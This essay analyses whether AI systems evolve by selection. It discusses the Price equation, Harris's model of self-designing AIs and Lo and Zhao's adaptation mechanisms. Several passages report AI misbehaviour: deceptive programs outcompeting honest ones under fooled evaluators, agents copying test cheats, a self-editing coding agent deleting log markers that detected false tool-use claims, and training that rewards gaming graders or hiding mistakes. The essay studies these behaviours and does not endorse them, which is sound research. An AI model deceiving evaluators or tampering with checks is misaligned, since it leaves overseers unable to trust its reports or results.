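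If behaviour is fixed at birth, the population can adapt only as the descendants of the few individuals with the right behaviour take over. For a shift in the odds from 50:50 to 80:20, Lo and Zhao's formula implies a delay of roughly 36 generations if one individual in a thousand starts out with the right behaviour, and 72 if one in a million does. If individuals instead learn, pass on what they have learned, and close 30% of the remaining gap to the right behaviour in each generation, more than 90% of the gap is gone after seven generations, however rare the right behaviour was at first. This population adapts much faster, yet selection in it grows weaker, because learning removes the differences in fitness that selection acts on. AI developers learn from their mistakes and build the lessons into the next model, so AI development looks much more like the case with learning.

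Lo and Zhao also give an example of speed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents working in parallel reached it in about 88 hours, sharing intermediate findings and building on the promising ones. This was a kind of selection among mathematical approaches, but nothing in the account suggests that agents which found good approaches left more copies of themselves.

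In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (*TIME*), Hendrycks (2023) points out that fruit flies have evolved noticeably in fewer than ten generations, and argues that AIs could evolve faster. But flies can evolve this quickly because a large population already carries many useful variants, and some flies leave far more offspring than others. If nearly everyone kept using a product regardless, selection would change it very little in ten generations.

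For the same reason, calendar time is a poor measure of how many generations have passed. If only a tenth of customers reconsider which AI agent to use each year, then one year in the worked example is a tenth of a generation, and selection adds 0.006 instead of 0.06.

**Variety.** To support the claim that a varied population adapts faster, Hendrycks cites a theorem of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which he summarises as saying that the rate of adaptation is proportional to "the variation". The theorem is about variation in fitness specifically. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it by putting fitness itself into the Price equation as the trait. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term vanishes and what remains is:

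change in mean fitness = Var(f) / (mean f)

In the worked example, the variance of fitness is 0.07, so average fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.07. If the three agents were equally fit, nothing would change, even if they behaved very differently. According to *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014), every formula for selection includes some measure of the variance in fitness. Harris adds that when offspring do differ from their parents, average fitness need not rise.

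The size of the fitness differences matters as well as their direction. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, warns against confusing covariance with correlation, since two quantities can be perfectly correlated even when one of them barely varies. If the fitnesses of the three agents were 0.98, 1.00 and 1.05, their correlation with doing the task alone would be unchanged, but selection would add 0.006 instead of 0.06. Yudkowsky also notes that only relative fitness counts. If demand for AI agents triples and every agent's use triples with it, no selection has taken place.

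Several of Hendrycks's reasons to expect variety are therefore weak reasons to expect selection. He argues that armies, companies and individuals will want AIs specialised for their own needs. These AIs would differ greatly, but a targeting system and a marketing assistant hardly compete. He also argues that a mixed group of AIs makes better decisions than a single one. A company that believes this will keep several models running, which protects the less popular ones.

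**Competition** is the most plausible of the three sources because it strengthens selection whenever it makes customers quicker to abandon a weaker product. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that pressure on AI agents could increase when they interact with other agents that are also adapting, especially if they have to cooperate or compete.

But competition can also work almost entirely through the transmission term. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones, which spreads capability and reduces the differences in fitness. Or suppose every company makes its agent 0.15 more independent because it fears losing customers to the others, and no customer actually moves. Competition has then caused the whole change, even though the selection term is zero.

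Hendrycks would probably still call this natural selection, because he thinks competition compels the people who are nominally in charge. The Price equation can't settle whether that label is right, because it doesn't include developers' reasons for making a change. It does show that he needs evidence about the pressure on designers, and that data about which AI systems gained users would not provide it.

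### Selection against luck

Variants can also spread by luck. One model may take off because a well-known programmer happened to try it first. The selection term includes such luck because it depends only on which variants spread and what traits they had. In a small population, selection will often appear to favour traits that made no difference. Among eight model families, a trait with no effect on success will typically show a correlation with success of about 0.38, positive or negative, by chance. Among 10,000 models, the figure is about 0.01.

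Over many generations, whether selection or chance determines which variant takes over depends on the population size multiplied by the faster variant's advantage. Suppose two variants have equal shares of a population of N, and one spreads faster by a small fraction s, so that s = 0.03 means 3% faster. Selection raises its share by about s/4 in each generation. If each member of the new generation gets its parent more or less at random, chance also moves the share up or down by about 1/(2√N). These random shifts partly cancel, so chance takes around N generations to move the share by a half, which is enough to eliminate one variant. In that time, selection would raise the share by around N × s/4 if the share could keep rising at the same rate. The faster variant therefore takes over reliably only when N × s is well above 1.

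Yudkowsky gives a related rule, that a new variant's chance of eventually taking over is about twice its advantage, or 6% for an advantage of 3%. This holds in large populations. For a population of any size, a standard formula in population genetics gives the chance as approximately:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

| | Eight frontier model families | 10,000 derivatives of open models |
|---|---|---|
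| N × s for a 3% advantage | 0.24 | 300 |
| Chance of taking over with the advantage | About 15% | About 6% |
| Chance of taking over with no advantage | 12.5% | 0.01% |

Among eight families, a 3% advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over by only about a fifth. Among 10,000 derivatives, it raises that chance almost 600-fold, although most variants with the advantage still disappear while they are rare.

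The figure of 10,000 is modest given how many models Hugging Face holds, but a raw count overstates the population that matters. Most of the Granite model's children had no children of their own, and when there are few parents, luck has more influence on which models become parents. Even so, selection among open models can probably act on much smaller advantages than selection among frontier families can.

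Frontier models have millions of customers, so luck averages out in determining which model people like best, provided they choose independently and don't simply accept whatever their employer bought. But customers choose whole models. When eight models differ in hundreds of traits, we can tell little about which trait made one win, even if the contest was perfectly fair. A habit of concealing mistakes would have to give its model a large advantage before selection among eight families could reliably favour it. With an advantage of 50%, N × s is 4, which begins to be enough.

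### A limit in bits

Measuring selection as information also shows how little it can do with only a few competitors. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely candidates takes three such questions, or three bits. If eight model families compete and the next generation descends entirely from the winner, selection has contributed at most three bits to what that generation is like. Ten such rounds, which would take five years at six months each, contribute at most 30 bits.

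The true figure would be lower. If everyone already knew that one family had a 90% chance of winning, the result would supply only about 0.75 bits on average. Losers also usually shrink rather than vanish, and the change in market shares in the worked example is less than 0.05 bits. Luck accounts for some of the total, and the rest is spread across all the traits that affect success.

Thirty bits can single out one possibility from about a billion, which is plenty for choosing among finished designs but very little for creating one. By a common estimate, English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so 30 bits would specify about six words. Selection among frontier families therefore cannot have built an elaborate ability, such as deceiving an overseer over several weeks, by accumulating small chance changes. If a frontier model has that ability, most of it came from its training or its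 designers.

This limit rules out the slow assembly of complex bad traits by market selection, but it does not prevent selection from spreading a bad trait that design has already supplied. A reader replying to Yudkowsky's essay imagined tiny self-copying robots with a circuit that stops them after a certain number of copies. If one robot's circuit breaks and its offspring inherit the fault, they will overrun the rest after a single step of selection, with no new complexity. AI has similar cases. Hendrycks's unscrupulous firm needs only to change the instruction "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". A person writes the new instruction, the model can already follow it, and choosing between the two takes one bit of information.

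The limit also doesn't apply to training itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's leading systems. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all of a model's weights slightly in whichever direction improves its score. It can put far more than three bits into a model. But the adjustments change one model without making some variants more numerous than others, so for a population of released models they belong in the transmission term. If training is counted as selection, then selection plainly dominates AI development, but it is selection for a score that developers chose, which is far from what Hendrycks means by natural.

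### Corporations, and whether AI is different

The argument from bits is older than modern AI. Yudkowsky's essay replied to the claim that evolution must occur wherever competitors with heritable traits have limited resources. He asks how much selection pressure there would be, using corporations as his main example. Corporations compete, sometimes fail, and occasionally spin off new firms. But a new firm depends heavily on who runs it, and chief executives cannot be copied. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, no more than four generations of selection can accumulate. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters. People design the complicated parts of a company, and selection through bankruptcy or survival adds only a few bits.

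The essayist Gwern reaches a similar view in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Large differences in efficiency between firms persist for decades, and new technology aside, the average firm seems little better run than it was 50 years ago. If corporations evolved, the best-run firm of that time should by now have filled every industry with its descendants. Gwern argues that corporations don't evolve because they cannot replicate, although they vary and undergo selection. Bankruptcy also provides only one bit of feedback on a firm's millions or billions of decisions, which does not reveal whether the accountant, the location or the chief executive was to blame.

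Both arguments apply fairly directly to AI companies. How well they apply to AI systems depends on the population, because Yudkowsky and Gwern emphasise unreliable copying most among the obstacles, and software can be copied perfectly. Gwern draws this contrast too, noting that we can copy a program such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, as often as we like and every copy will play as well as the original.

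Yudkowsky lists what a population needs for selection to build complex adaptations. Its members must replicate, differ substantially in traits and reproduction, pass on traits accurately over many generations, and be replaced quickly. The link between traits and reproductive success must also last. The table gives rough judgements on the main conditions, assuming a new flagship model every six months.

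| | Frontier model families | Open models and derivatives | Behaviours passing between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number competing | About eight | Hundreds of thousands | Up to thousands in one system |
| Differences in spread | Often large, but partly due to brand and default settings | Large | Large |
| How long a trait lasts | Several releases, if engineers keep it | Often one or two generations | Often a single task |
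| Generations in a year | About two | A few to a hundred or so | Thousands |

Frontier model families are too few and turn over too slowly for selection to spread small advantages. Yudkowsky writes that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, which would take 384 years at two releases a year. No plausible product cycle is fast enough for that, so only large advantages can matter at the frontier.

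Behaviours have the opposite problem, in that selection on them can be strong but they often don't persist. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents more than four times as often as cheats written by the experimenters, a very large difference in fitness. If the cheats on show were split evenly between the two kinds and nothing else differed, a single round of copying would raise the agent-written share from 50% to 81%, which is faster than almost anything spreads in biology. But the behaviour mostly disappeared when the problem or the agent changed, so these rounds of selection could not build on one another.

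The change that selection can accumulate depends on how much of it is lost in each new generation. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier paper in Frank's series, describes how selection often improves a trait while transmission degrades it, until the two balance. If selection raises a trait by 0.06 in every generation and redesign then undoes half of the total gain so far, the lasting gain settles at 0.06. If redesign undoes only a tenth, the gain can climb towards 0.54, as long as the differences in fitness persist. A laboratory that looks for an unwanted trait and trains against it can therefore keep the effect small even when selection is steady. If the laboratory can't detect the trait, redesign may undo little of the gain, and the effect can grow much larger.

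Open models come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions. They are numerous, they can be copied exactly, and developers constantly release new derivatives. They fall short on depth, because most downloads on Hugging Face go to models with a short line of descent. The case against cumulative selection would be much weaker for open models if developers began building mainly on long chains of derivatives and chose each parent by how well it had spread.

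Gwern's essay also gives the best reason to think a few bits of selection could matter a great deal. Gwern argues that many systems learn on two levels. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, is inefficient but hard to game. It shapes a fast inner process that does most of the learning but may optimize for the wrong thing. One example is a DeepMind project that trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game *Quake*. Within each game, the agents learned quickly from points for actions such as taking a flag. Between sets of matches, the program replaced poor performers with altered copies of better ones, based only on who had won. This outer selection acted on how much each kind of point counted for each agent and on the settings that governed its learning. It supplied far less information than the inner training, but it changed what that training optimized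 for.

Something similar could happen with AI products. In *TIME*, Hendrycks describes social media platforms whose recommendation algorithms hook users, and which outcompete platforms that refuse to use such algorithms. Market selection only has to favour companies that train their algorithms to increase viewing time over companies that train them to leave users satisfied. That might take a single bit of information, because training then finds how to hook users.

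The analogy with *Quake* is imperfect, because the market rarely replaces a failing company with an altered copy of a successful one. More often, the failing company's managers notice that a rival is growing and adopt its target. The target still spreads through the industry, but this counts as transmission because people are changing their own products.

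## How much of the change is design

Most mutations make an organism slightly worse. As Harris explains, selection in biology raises average fitness while mutation lowers it, so a biologist can credit selection for a well-made eye almost by default. The same inference doesn't work for AI, because engineers design new versions to improve on the old ones. The variation is therefore directed, and the transmission term of the Price equation can be large and positive. A laboratory's next model may be far better than its last even if no version spread at another's expense. This is the best reason to think that Hendrycks has stretched the evolutionary analogy too far.

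Design can also make leaps that step-by-step selection can't. If a new architecture breaks ten other parts of a system, engineers can repair all ten before they release it. In natural selection, every intermediate version has to survive and reproduce. Lo and Zhao cite a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that artificial organisms might one day control their own evolution. Farmer and Belin expected this to go far faster than biological evolution, because the organisms would pass on acquired traits directly and innovate by design.

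However, variation is directed only for the traits that developers aim at. If they train a model for higher scores on coding tests and the new version also hides its failures more often, the gain in coding is directed, but the change in honesty is a side effect that might have gone either way. Traits that developers neither aim at nor measure may change nearly as unpredictably as they would through mutation. Many of the traits that worry Hendrycks are of this kind, so evidence that engineers cause most capability gains is much weaker evidence that they control everything else.

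### Gradient descent compared with mutation

Gradient descent calculates the best direction in which to adjust every weight at once, whereas improvement by mutation and culling requires making many random variants, testing each one and keeping the best.

In large models, a small gradient step makes far more progress than a random change of the same size. With a billion weights, the random change typically moves the model only about 1/√1,000,000,000, or three parts in 100,000, as far in the best direction as the gradient step does. Making 1,000 random mutants and keeping the best one raises this to about one part in 10,000. Mutation and selection could eventually make the same progress, but they would need vastly more trials.

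The researcher Nora Belrose based an argument for optimism on this difference in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Parents and animal trainers have to treat a brain as a black box. They can reward, punish and set an example, but they can't see most of what the brain is doing or adjust its connections. Belrose calls artificial neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argues, the weights that produce the plan would be among those gradient descent adjusts. In her view, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, because the plan does nothing to earn better feedback and training favours the simplest solution that performs well.

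Belrose later wrote the essay *AI is easy to control* with the AI researcher Quintin Pope. Some critics took its term "white box" to mean that researchers understand what goes on inside a model, which they mostly don't. In a comment under *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Pope replied that the claim is about optimization, and that gradient descent gives better control than black-box methods even if the person using it has no idea how the model works. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that access to the weights still doesn't let developers control what an AI thinks about.

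Gradient descent is a much more powerful tool than mutation, but it optimizes whatever score developers choose, even a badly chosen one, so how reassuring Belrose's argument is depends on that score. If a hidden plan lowers the model's score in training, gradient descent will tend to remove it. If concealment raises the score, for example because human graders prefer answers that gloss over mistakes, gradient descent will strengthen concealment just as efficiently. If a plan makes no difference to behaviour during training, only the bias toward simple solutions works against it, and Belrose gives no measure of how strong that bias is.

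### Training as evolution, and the market as evolution

Belrose calls the analogy from evolution "now-debunked" and links to a post by Pope for the details. Writers on AI draw two different analogies from evolution, so it matters which one Belrose means.

The training analogy compares a training run to the evolution of a species, and the finished model to a human being. Evolution optimized people purely for reproduction, yet people happily use contraception, so a model trained to do one thing may end up wanting another. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, this is the main argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for expecting current alignment methods to fail. The market analogy, which Hendrycks uses, compares AI systems to the members of a population, some of which spread faster than others.

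Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead in many fields at once while the methods that kept AI safe stop working. Its proponents often point out that the human brain improved slowly over millions of years of evolution, and then civilization took off very quickly by evolutionary standards.

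Pope explains the human leap with a bottleneck that AI development lacks. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survived, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

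AI developers have no comparable store of discarded learning to draw on, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. Pope argues that to recreate the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective didn't include what people want, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process meant to shape it, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks nobody would do this, even if they cared only about capability, because it would waste so much computing power.

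This seems to be a good explanation of why the human leap is weak evidence for a similar leap in AI. But Pope goes further and argues that if we understand the mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting the rate of AI development, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. Mowshowitz has a point, because showing that one episode in evolutionary history had a special cause doesn't show that we can learn nothing from selection in general.

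*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a middle course by comparing training with selective breeding. Breeders choose animals for the behaviour they want, whereas human values evolved without anyone selecting for them. The comparison still understates developers' control, since breeders cannot adjust an animal's neurons.

None of this refutes the market analogy, because a developer who chooses gradient descent over an evolutionary algorithm to train a model still can't choose whether some released models spread faster than others. Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction when they set aside instrumental convergence and address only the claim that AI systems actually undergo natural selection.

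Pope's and Belrose's arguments affect the market analogy indirectly, through the transmission term. The better engineers are at shaping a model in training, the more of the change in the population they will cause directly, and the more easily they can remove a trait that the market rewards. Pope also gives a reason to expect good traits to survive a redesign. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and expects no pair of them to interfere catastrophically. For example, a method of training on human feedback should still work after engineers change the size of the model or the optimizer. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. This is a forecast rather than a test result, and Pope urges researchers to measure the interference.

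He also allows that AI progress could become very fast in other ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, or they could find and refine their own training data. The second worries him more, since models get their values largely from their data and the feedback could move them away from human values. In both cases AIs would take over some of the design from people, so a change could be designed without any person intending it.

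### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen asked at Marginal Revolution for a formal model that included how people deal with AI. He pointed out that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. Hendrycks expects ruthless agents to win, but Cowen doubted that people generally look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He thought how much they do would depend on context, with trading bots perhaps more ruthless than most.

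Cowen also wanted the model to include contracts. Economists study how a "principal", such as an employer, can pay an "agent" according to results, so that the agent does what the principal wants even when nobody is watching. Cowen suggested that if AIs cared only about their average reward and not about risk, such contracts might work perfectly, as they can with people. If AIs disliked risk, they would shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirked completely, people might stop investing in them, which would be a form of selection.

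By 2026 researchers had produced models that supply part of this. In Harris's model, people control which AIs reproduce. Lo and Zhao compare selection with learning and deliberate search, and they mention two companion papers. One, which they wrote with Thomas Brennan, is about an AI agent's choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The other is about when selection among interacting human and artificial populations produces AI behaviour that benefits people, and whether that behaviour lasts, which is close to the question Cowen posed. Neither Harris's model nor Lo and Zhao's comparison includes contracts.

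### Harris's tree of programs

Harris describes a stage that AI development has only begun to enter, at which AIs design their successors and people decide which successors to run. The model works as follows:

1. Every possible program is a point on an infinite branching tree. There are so many possible programs (about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion that fit in a terabyte) that Harris assumes evolution never returns to the same one.
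2. Each program suggests successors with certain probabilities. People do not control these probabilities, which follow mechanically from what the program does when it runs.
3. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. This amount is the program's fitness.
4. A successor's share of the next generation is proportional to its parent's share, multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent suggests that successor.

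Fitness doesn't have to rise under these rules. If each program has only one possible successor, and that successor is always worse, people can only fund worse and worse programs.

Early success can also mislead people when they do have a choice. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If A and B start with equal shares, A's line makes up 60% of the population after one generation. After five generations it makes up less than 9%, because B's line has doubled every generation while A's stopped growing after the first. Harris calls the long-run average growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. In the long run, a program succeeds by designing descendants that are good designers themselves, whatever its own fitness.

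Something similar happens in biology, where a population on a high but narrow fitness peak keeps losing offspring because mutations move them off the peak. By Harris's formula for two traits, a narrow peak still loses to one half as high if the lower peak is ten times wider and a typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak is wide. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which is called "survival of the flattest".

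Harris then shows that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance, η, of leaving a locked copy of itself. A locked copy is as fit as the original, and its only successors are more locked copies. These copies keep growing at the rate the original achieved, however badly its other successors turn out, and the fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything else.

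Under the weaker condition that every program has a chance of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, average fitness may keep fluctuating. Harris proves only that the long-run average growth factor will not stay below η times the maximum. If η is 0.1, the guarantee is a tenth of the maximum.

High fitness also does not guarantee a good outcome for people. If each program can do only limited harm and usefulness varies smoothly with fitness, average usefulness settles at the value that corresponds to maximum fitness. But if a single badly misaligned program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

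### When deception adds to fitness

Harris applies the model to a case in which people judge AIs and the AIs can fool them. Each program has a level of capability and a level of deception, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes. The two traits vary independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under the same two conditions as before, the population converges on the maximum of both traits, because a program that is highly capable and highly deceptive is fitter than one that is only capable or only deceptive.

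Suppose that capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceiver has 12. If the two start with equal shares, the honest program's descendants make up about 14% of the combined population after ten generations and less than 1% after 26. Evaluators keep getting better AIs, which could make the problem easy to overlook.

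The result assumes that deception is advantageous on average. Suppose evaluators punish the deceivers they catch, so that an undetected deception gains 2 units and a detected one loses 10. Deception then loses more than it gains, on average, once evaluators catch more than one attempt in six. Above that rate honesty is the fitter strategy, and the same theorem implies that selection will favour it. Which strategy selection favours therefore depends on how often evaluators catch deception and how they respond to it.

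Harris suggests that purely automated criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, could reduce selection for deceiving people, though he accepts that AIs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on an automated test. Replacing human judges may therefore only change which kind of cheating selection favors.

Harris notes that the model leaves out communication between AIs, coalitions, strategic interaction, the merging of codebases and the partial reuse of older systems. AI developers already merge models, and agents already copy one another's methods. Programs and people in the model also can't adapt to each other, so people's verdict on a given program never changes, and a trick that fools evaluators once will always fool them. In reality, most customers who were delighted with a chatbot in 2023 would refuse to use it now. The model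 treats the population as a continuous quantity, so chance plays no part, and the theorem gives no indication of how many generations convergence would take. Both omissions are serious when there are only a handful of frontier models and two generations a year.

Selection still matters when design produces large, purposeful changes, provided enough generations pass and the standard of success stays the same. In Harris's model, design accounts for every new program in the tree, and successors may have almost nothing in common with their parents, but people's choices about computing power still determine which programs eventually fill the population.

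### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao's model, in which individuals choose between two actions and the odds of success suddenly change, allows a direct comparison of speed. They measure maladaptation by how much more slowly a population grows than it would with the best behaviour. Three mechanisms can reduce this loss:

- Darwinian adaptation: individuals can't change their behaviour, and those with the better behaviour leave more descendants.
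- Lamarckian adaptation: individuals also learn, and pass on part of what they have learned.
- Agent-directed adaptation: individuals also generate several variants of their behaviour in each generation. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from there.

In the main numerical example, the chance that one of the actions succeeds rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour, learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and each variant closes a random fraction of up to half. The table gives the average number of generations needed to remove 99% of the loss.

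| Mechanism | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation would never happen if nobody started with the right behaviour. The speed of Lamarckian adaptation depends on how much people or programs learn and how faithfully they pass it on. Adding variants always speeds up agent-directed adaptation, but with diminishing returns, as the small gain from ten variants suggests. If variants cost money, the number that minimises cost is higher when problems are easy, learning is weak and experiments are cheap.

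In this example, if learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap in each generation, the population would adapt more slowly in the long run than it would without learning. Learning this slow gradually removes the differences in fitness that selection would have acted on, and it doesn't improve the population enough to make up for the weaker selection.

The size of the advantage for agent-directed adaptation also depends partly on the assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction by a random distance, and the evaluator always identifies the best one. Real engineers try many changes that make a system worse, and they often can't tell which of two versions is better. I would not use these numbers to forecast the speed of AI development, but the ranking is plausible whenever learning is reasonably effective.

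Lo and Zhao's result about direction is more important here. They consider an evaluator with the wrong target, so search and learning move behaviour towards that target instead of the best behaviour. The agents then improve on the evaluator's measure exactly as fast as before, but their true performance never reaches the optimum, and generating more variants only gets them to the wrong target sooner. Lo and Zhao cite earlier evidence that this happens in practice, including Gao and colleagues' finding that stronger optimization against a learned measure of quality can widen the gap between the measure and true quality.

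In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because individuals who kept the right behaviour leave more descendants. This can take a long time when the evaluator is nearly right. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose an action 60% of the time. If the evaluator's target is 40%, a correct minority of one in 10,000 takes about 114 generations to reach half the population. If the target is 55%, it takes about 1,800 generations, because individuals who are only slightly wrong leave almost as many descendants.

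Lo and Zhao treat selection as a safeguard, while Hendrycks treats it as the danger. Lo and Zhao can do so because they define the best behaviour as whatever makes a population grow fastest. If an AI product spreads fastest by making its users dependent on it, selection would push a well-meaning developer's design in that direction. Selection on real outcomes is a useful check on a faulty test only if the outcomes that make a system spread are also the ones people want.

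### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025), which automatically edits coding agents, is a literal case of evolutionary search. It starts with a single agent. In each round, an agent from the archive rewrites its own code, and agents with higher test scores are more likely to become parents. The language model inside the agents stays the same, so only the surrounding code evolves.

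Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Those scores are now out of date, but the experiment still helps separate selection from design.

Zhang and colleagues found that the system improved less when they removed the archive of varied ancestors, so selection did make a difference. But it could have supplied only a little of the information in the final agent. Choosing one parent from a growing archive in each of 80 rounds, and then choosing the best agent at the end, provides at most about 400 bits, or around 80 words of English by the rule of thumb of one bit per letter. Selection decided which lines of work continued, but the language model supplied the rest of the information when it wrote the code, so nearly all the construction was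 design.

The experiment also produced a small example of Lo and Zhao's wrong target. Some agents had claimed to use software tools that they had not run, so the researchers scored agents on this problem, using markers in the logs to detect false claims. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers without solving the problem. A capable program wrote this change to improve a score, so the variation was directed, but it was not the improvement that people wanted. The case shows that such changes can occur, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do or how often reviewers would miss them.

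Researchers have since extended the approach. Lo and Zhao cite two examples from 2026. AIDE² is a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results, and Lee and colleagues worked on self-improvement by groups of agents. In such experiments, people are still the breeders, because they build the tests and supply the computing power. But they no longer write each new variant, so Harris's division of labour, with AIs as designers and people as funders, fairly describes at least some current research.

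### Do traits evolve during training?

The training analogy fits reinforcement learning better than other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the tasks are varied, this might favour strategies that work across many environments over habits that help in only a few.

A toy calculation suggests why variety could have this effect. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, split evenly among its environments. A habit that is rewarded in only one environment gets reinforcement from 500 updates if there are two environments, but from only ten if there are 100. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it could benefit from all 1,000 updates, however many environments there are. More varied training therefore gives the general strategy a larger advantage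 over local habits. That strategy might be genuine helpfulness, if that scores well everywhere, or gaming the grader.

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the probability of a behaviour by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The same rule gives a variant's share of the next generation under selection, with fitness in place of reward. If a model starts out cheating 10% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of cheating rather than working honestly by 1.5, it will cheat about 86% of the time after ten updates.

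Reinforcement learning is also closer to trial and error than the training Belrose described. When a model learns to predict text, the right answer is available at every step, so gradient descent can push the model directly towards it. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour usually has to occur by chance before training can reward it. This is something like variation and competition among behaviours inside a single model.

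So reinforcement learning supports the part of the training analogy that compares AI development to breeding, since developers set the test and get whatever passes it, including strategies they never considered. It doesn't support the part that Pope attacked, because it gives no reason to expect a sudden leap like the rise of human culture. Pope attributed that leap to an inner learner with billions of times more optimization than the outer process.

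In the market analogy, this competition among behaviours still belongs to the transmission term, like the rest of training. It could also make an unwanted trait common without any market selection. If training spreads a habit of gaming the grader through a model, every copy will have that habit at release.

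## Who does the selecting, and whether competition overrides them

People decide which AI models to release, and customers decide which to use. Boudry and Friederich base their case against Hendrycks on these decisions. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that competition between AI products can be ruthless, but they argue that the result of selection depends on what the selectors want. If developers, customers and regulators want docile AI, stronger selection will only make AI docile faster. If Boudry and Friederich are right, we can't infer from the strength of selection whether AI will become selfish.

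People can guide evolution in two ways, by designing the variants and by choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more important. A farmer who knows no genetics can't control how puppies differ, but can still change a breed by deciding which ones reproduce.

### Methodical and unconscious selection

Charles Darwin prepared readers of *On the Origin of Species* for natural selection by first describing how people change animals and plants. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a faster horse, and mates animals to reach it. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best, with no plan for the breed, and the breed changes anyway. Darwin used this as an intermediate case between methodical selection and natural selection, in which nobody chooses. He also wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas natural selection preserves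 whatever is good for the organism.

A trait that helps an animal at people's expense should therefore do well in the wild and badly under domestication. Biting to defend food may help a wild dog, but it can get a pet put down.

Unconscious selection deserves more attention than Boudry and Friederich give it. Customers select unconsciously when they drop one chatbot for another, unlike a laboratory that methodically selects its most honest prototype for release, and much of the AI market works through such unconscious choices. Unconscious selection still tends to please the selector, so it's unlikely to produce the equivalent of a dog that attacks its owner, but it can produce traits that the selector would reject on reflection. A preference for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe, and customers' preference for agreement may similarly produce chatbots that flatter them.

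Domestication also has limits. In a plain-language version of Boudry and Friederich's paper, Boudry notes that dogs still sometimes bite, and that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding. He thinks developers should aim higher, for AI without a hint of self-preservation instinct. This may be easier than breeding dogs was, because AI has no wild ancestor whose instincts must be bred out. But language models learn from text written by people, who do have such instincts.

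### The Siberian foxes

The best-known experiment on domestication began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut set out to breed tame foxes. They started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every year the team scored the foxes on how they reacted to people and, according to *Human Social Evolution*, bred from about the tamest 10%. They did not train the animals, so that any lasting change would come from breeding.

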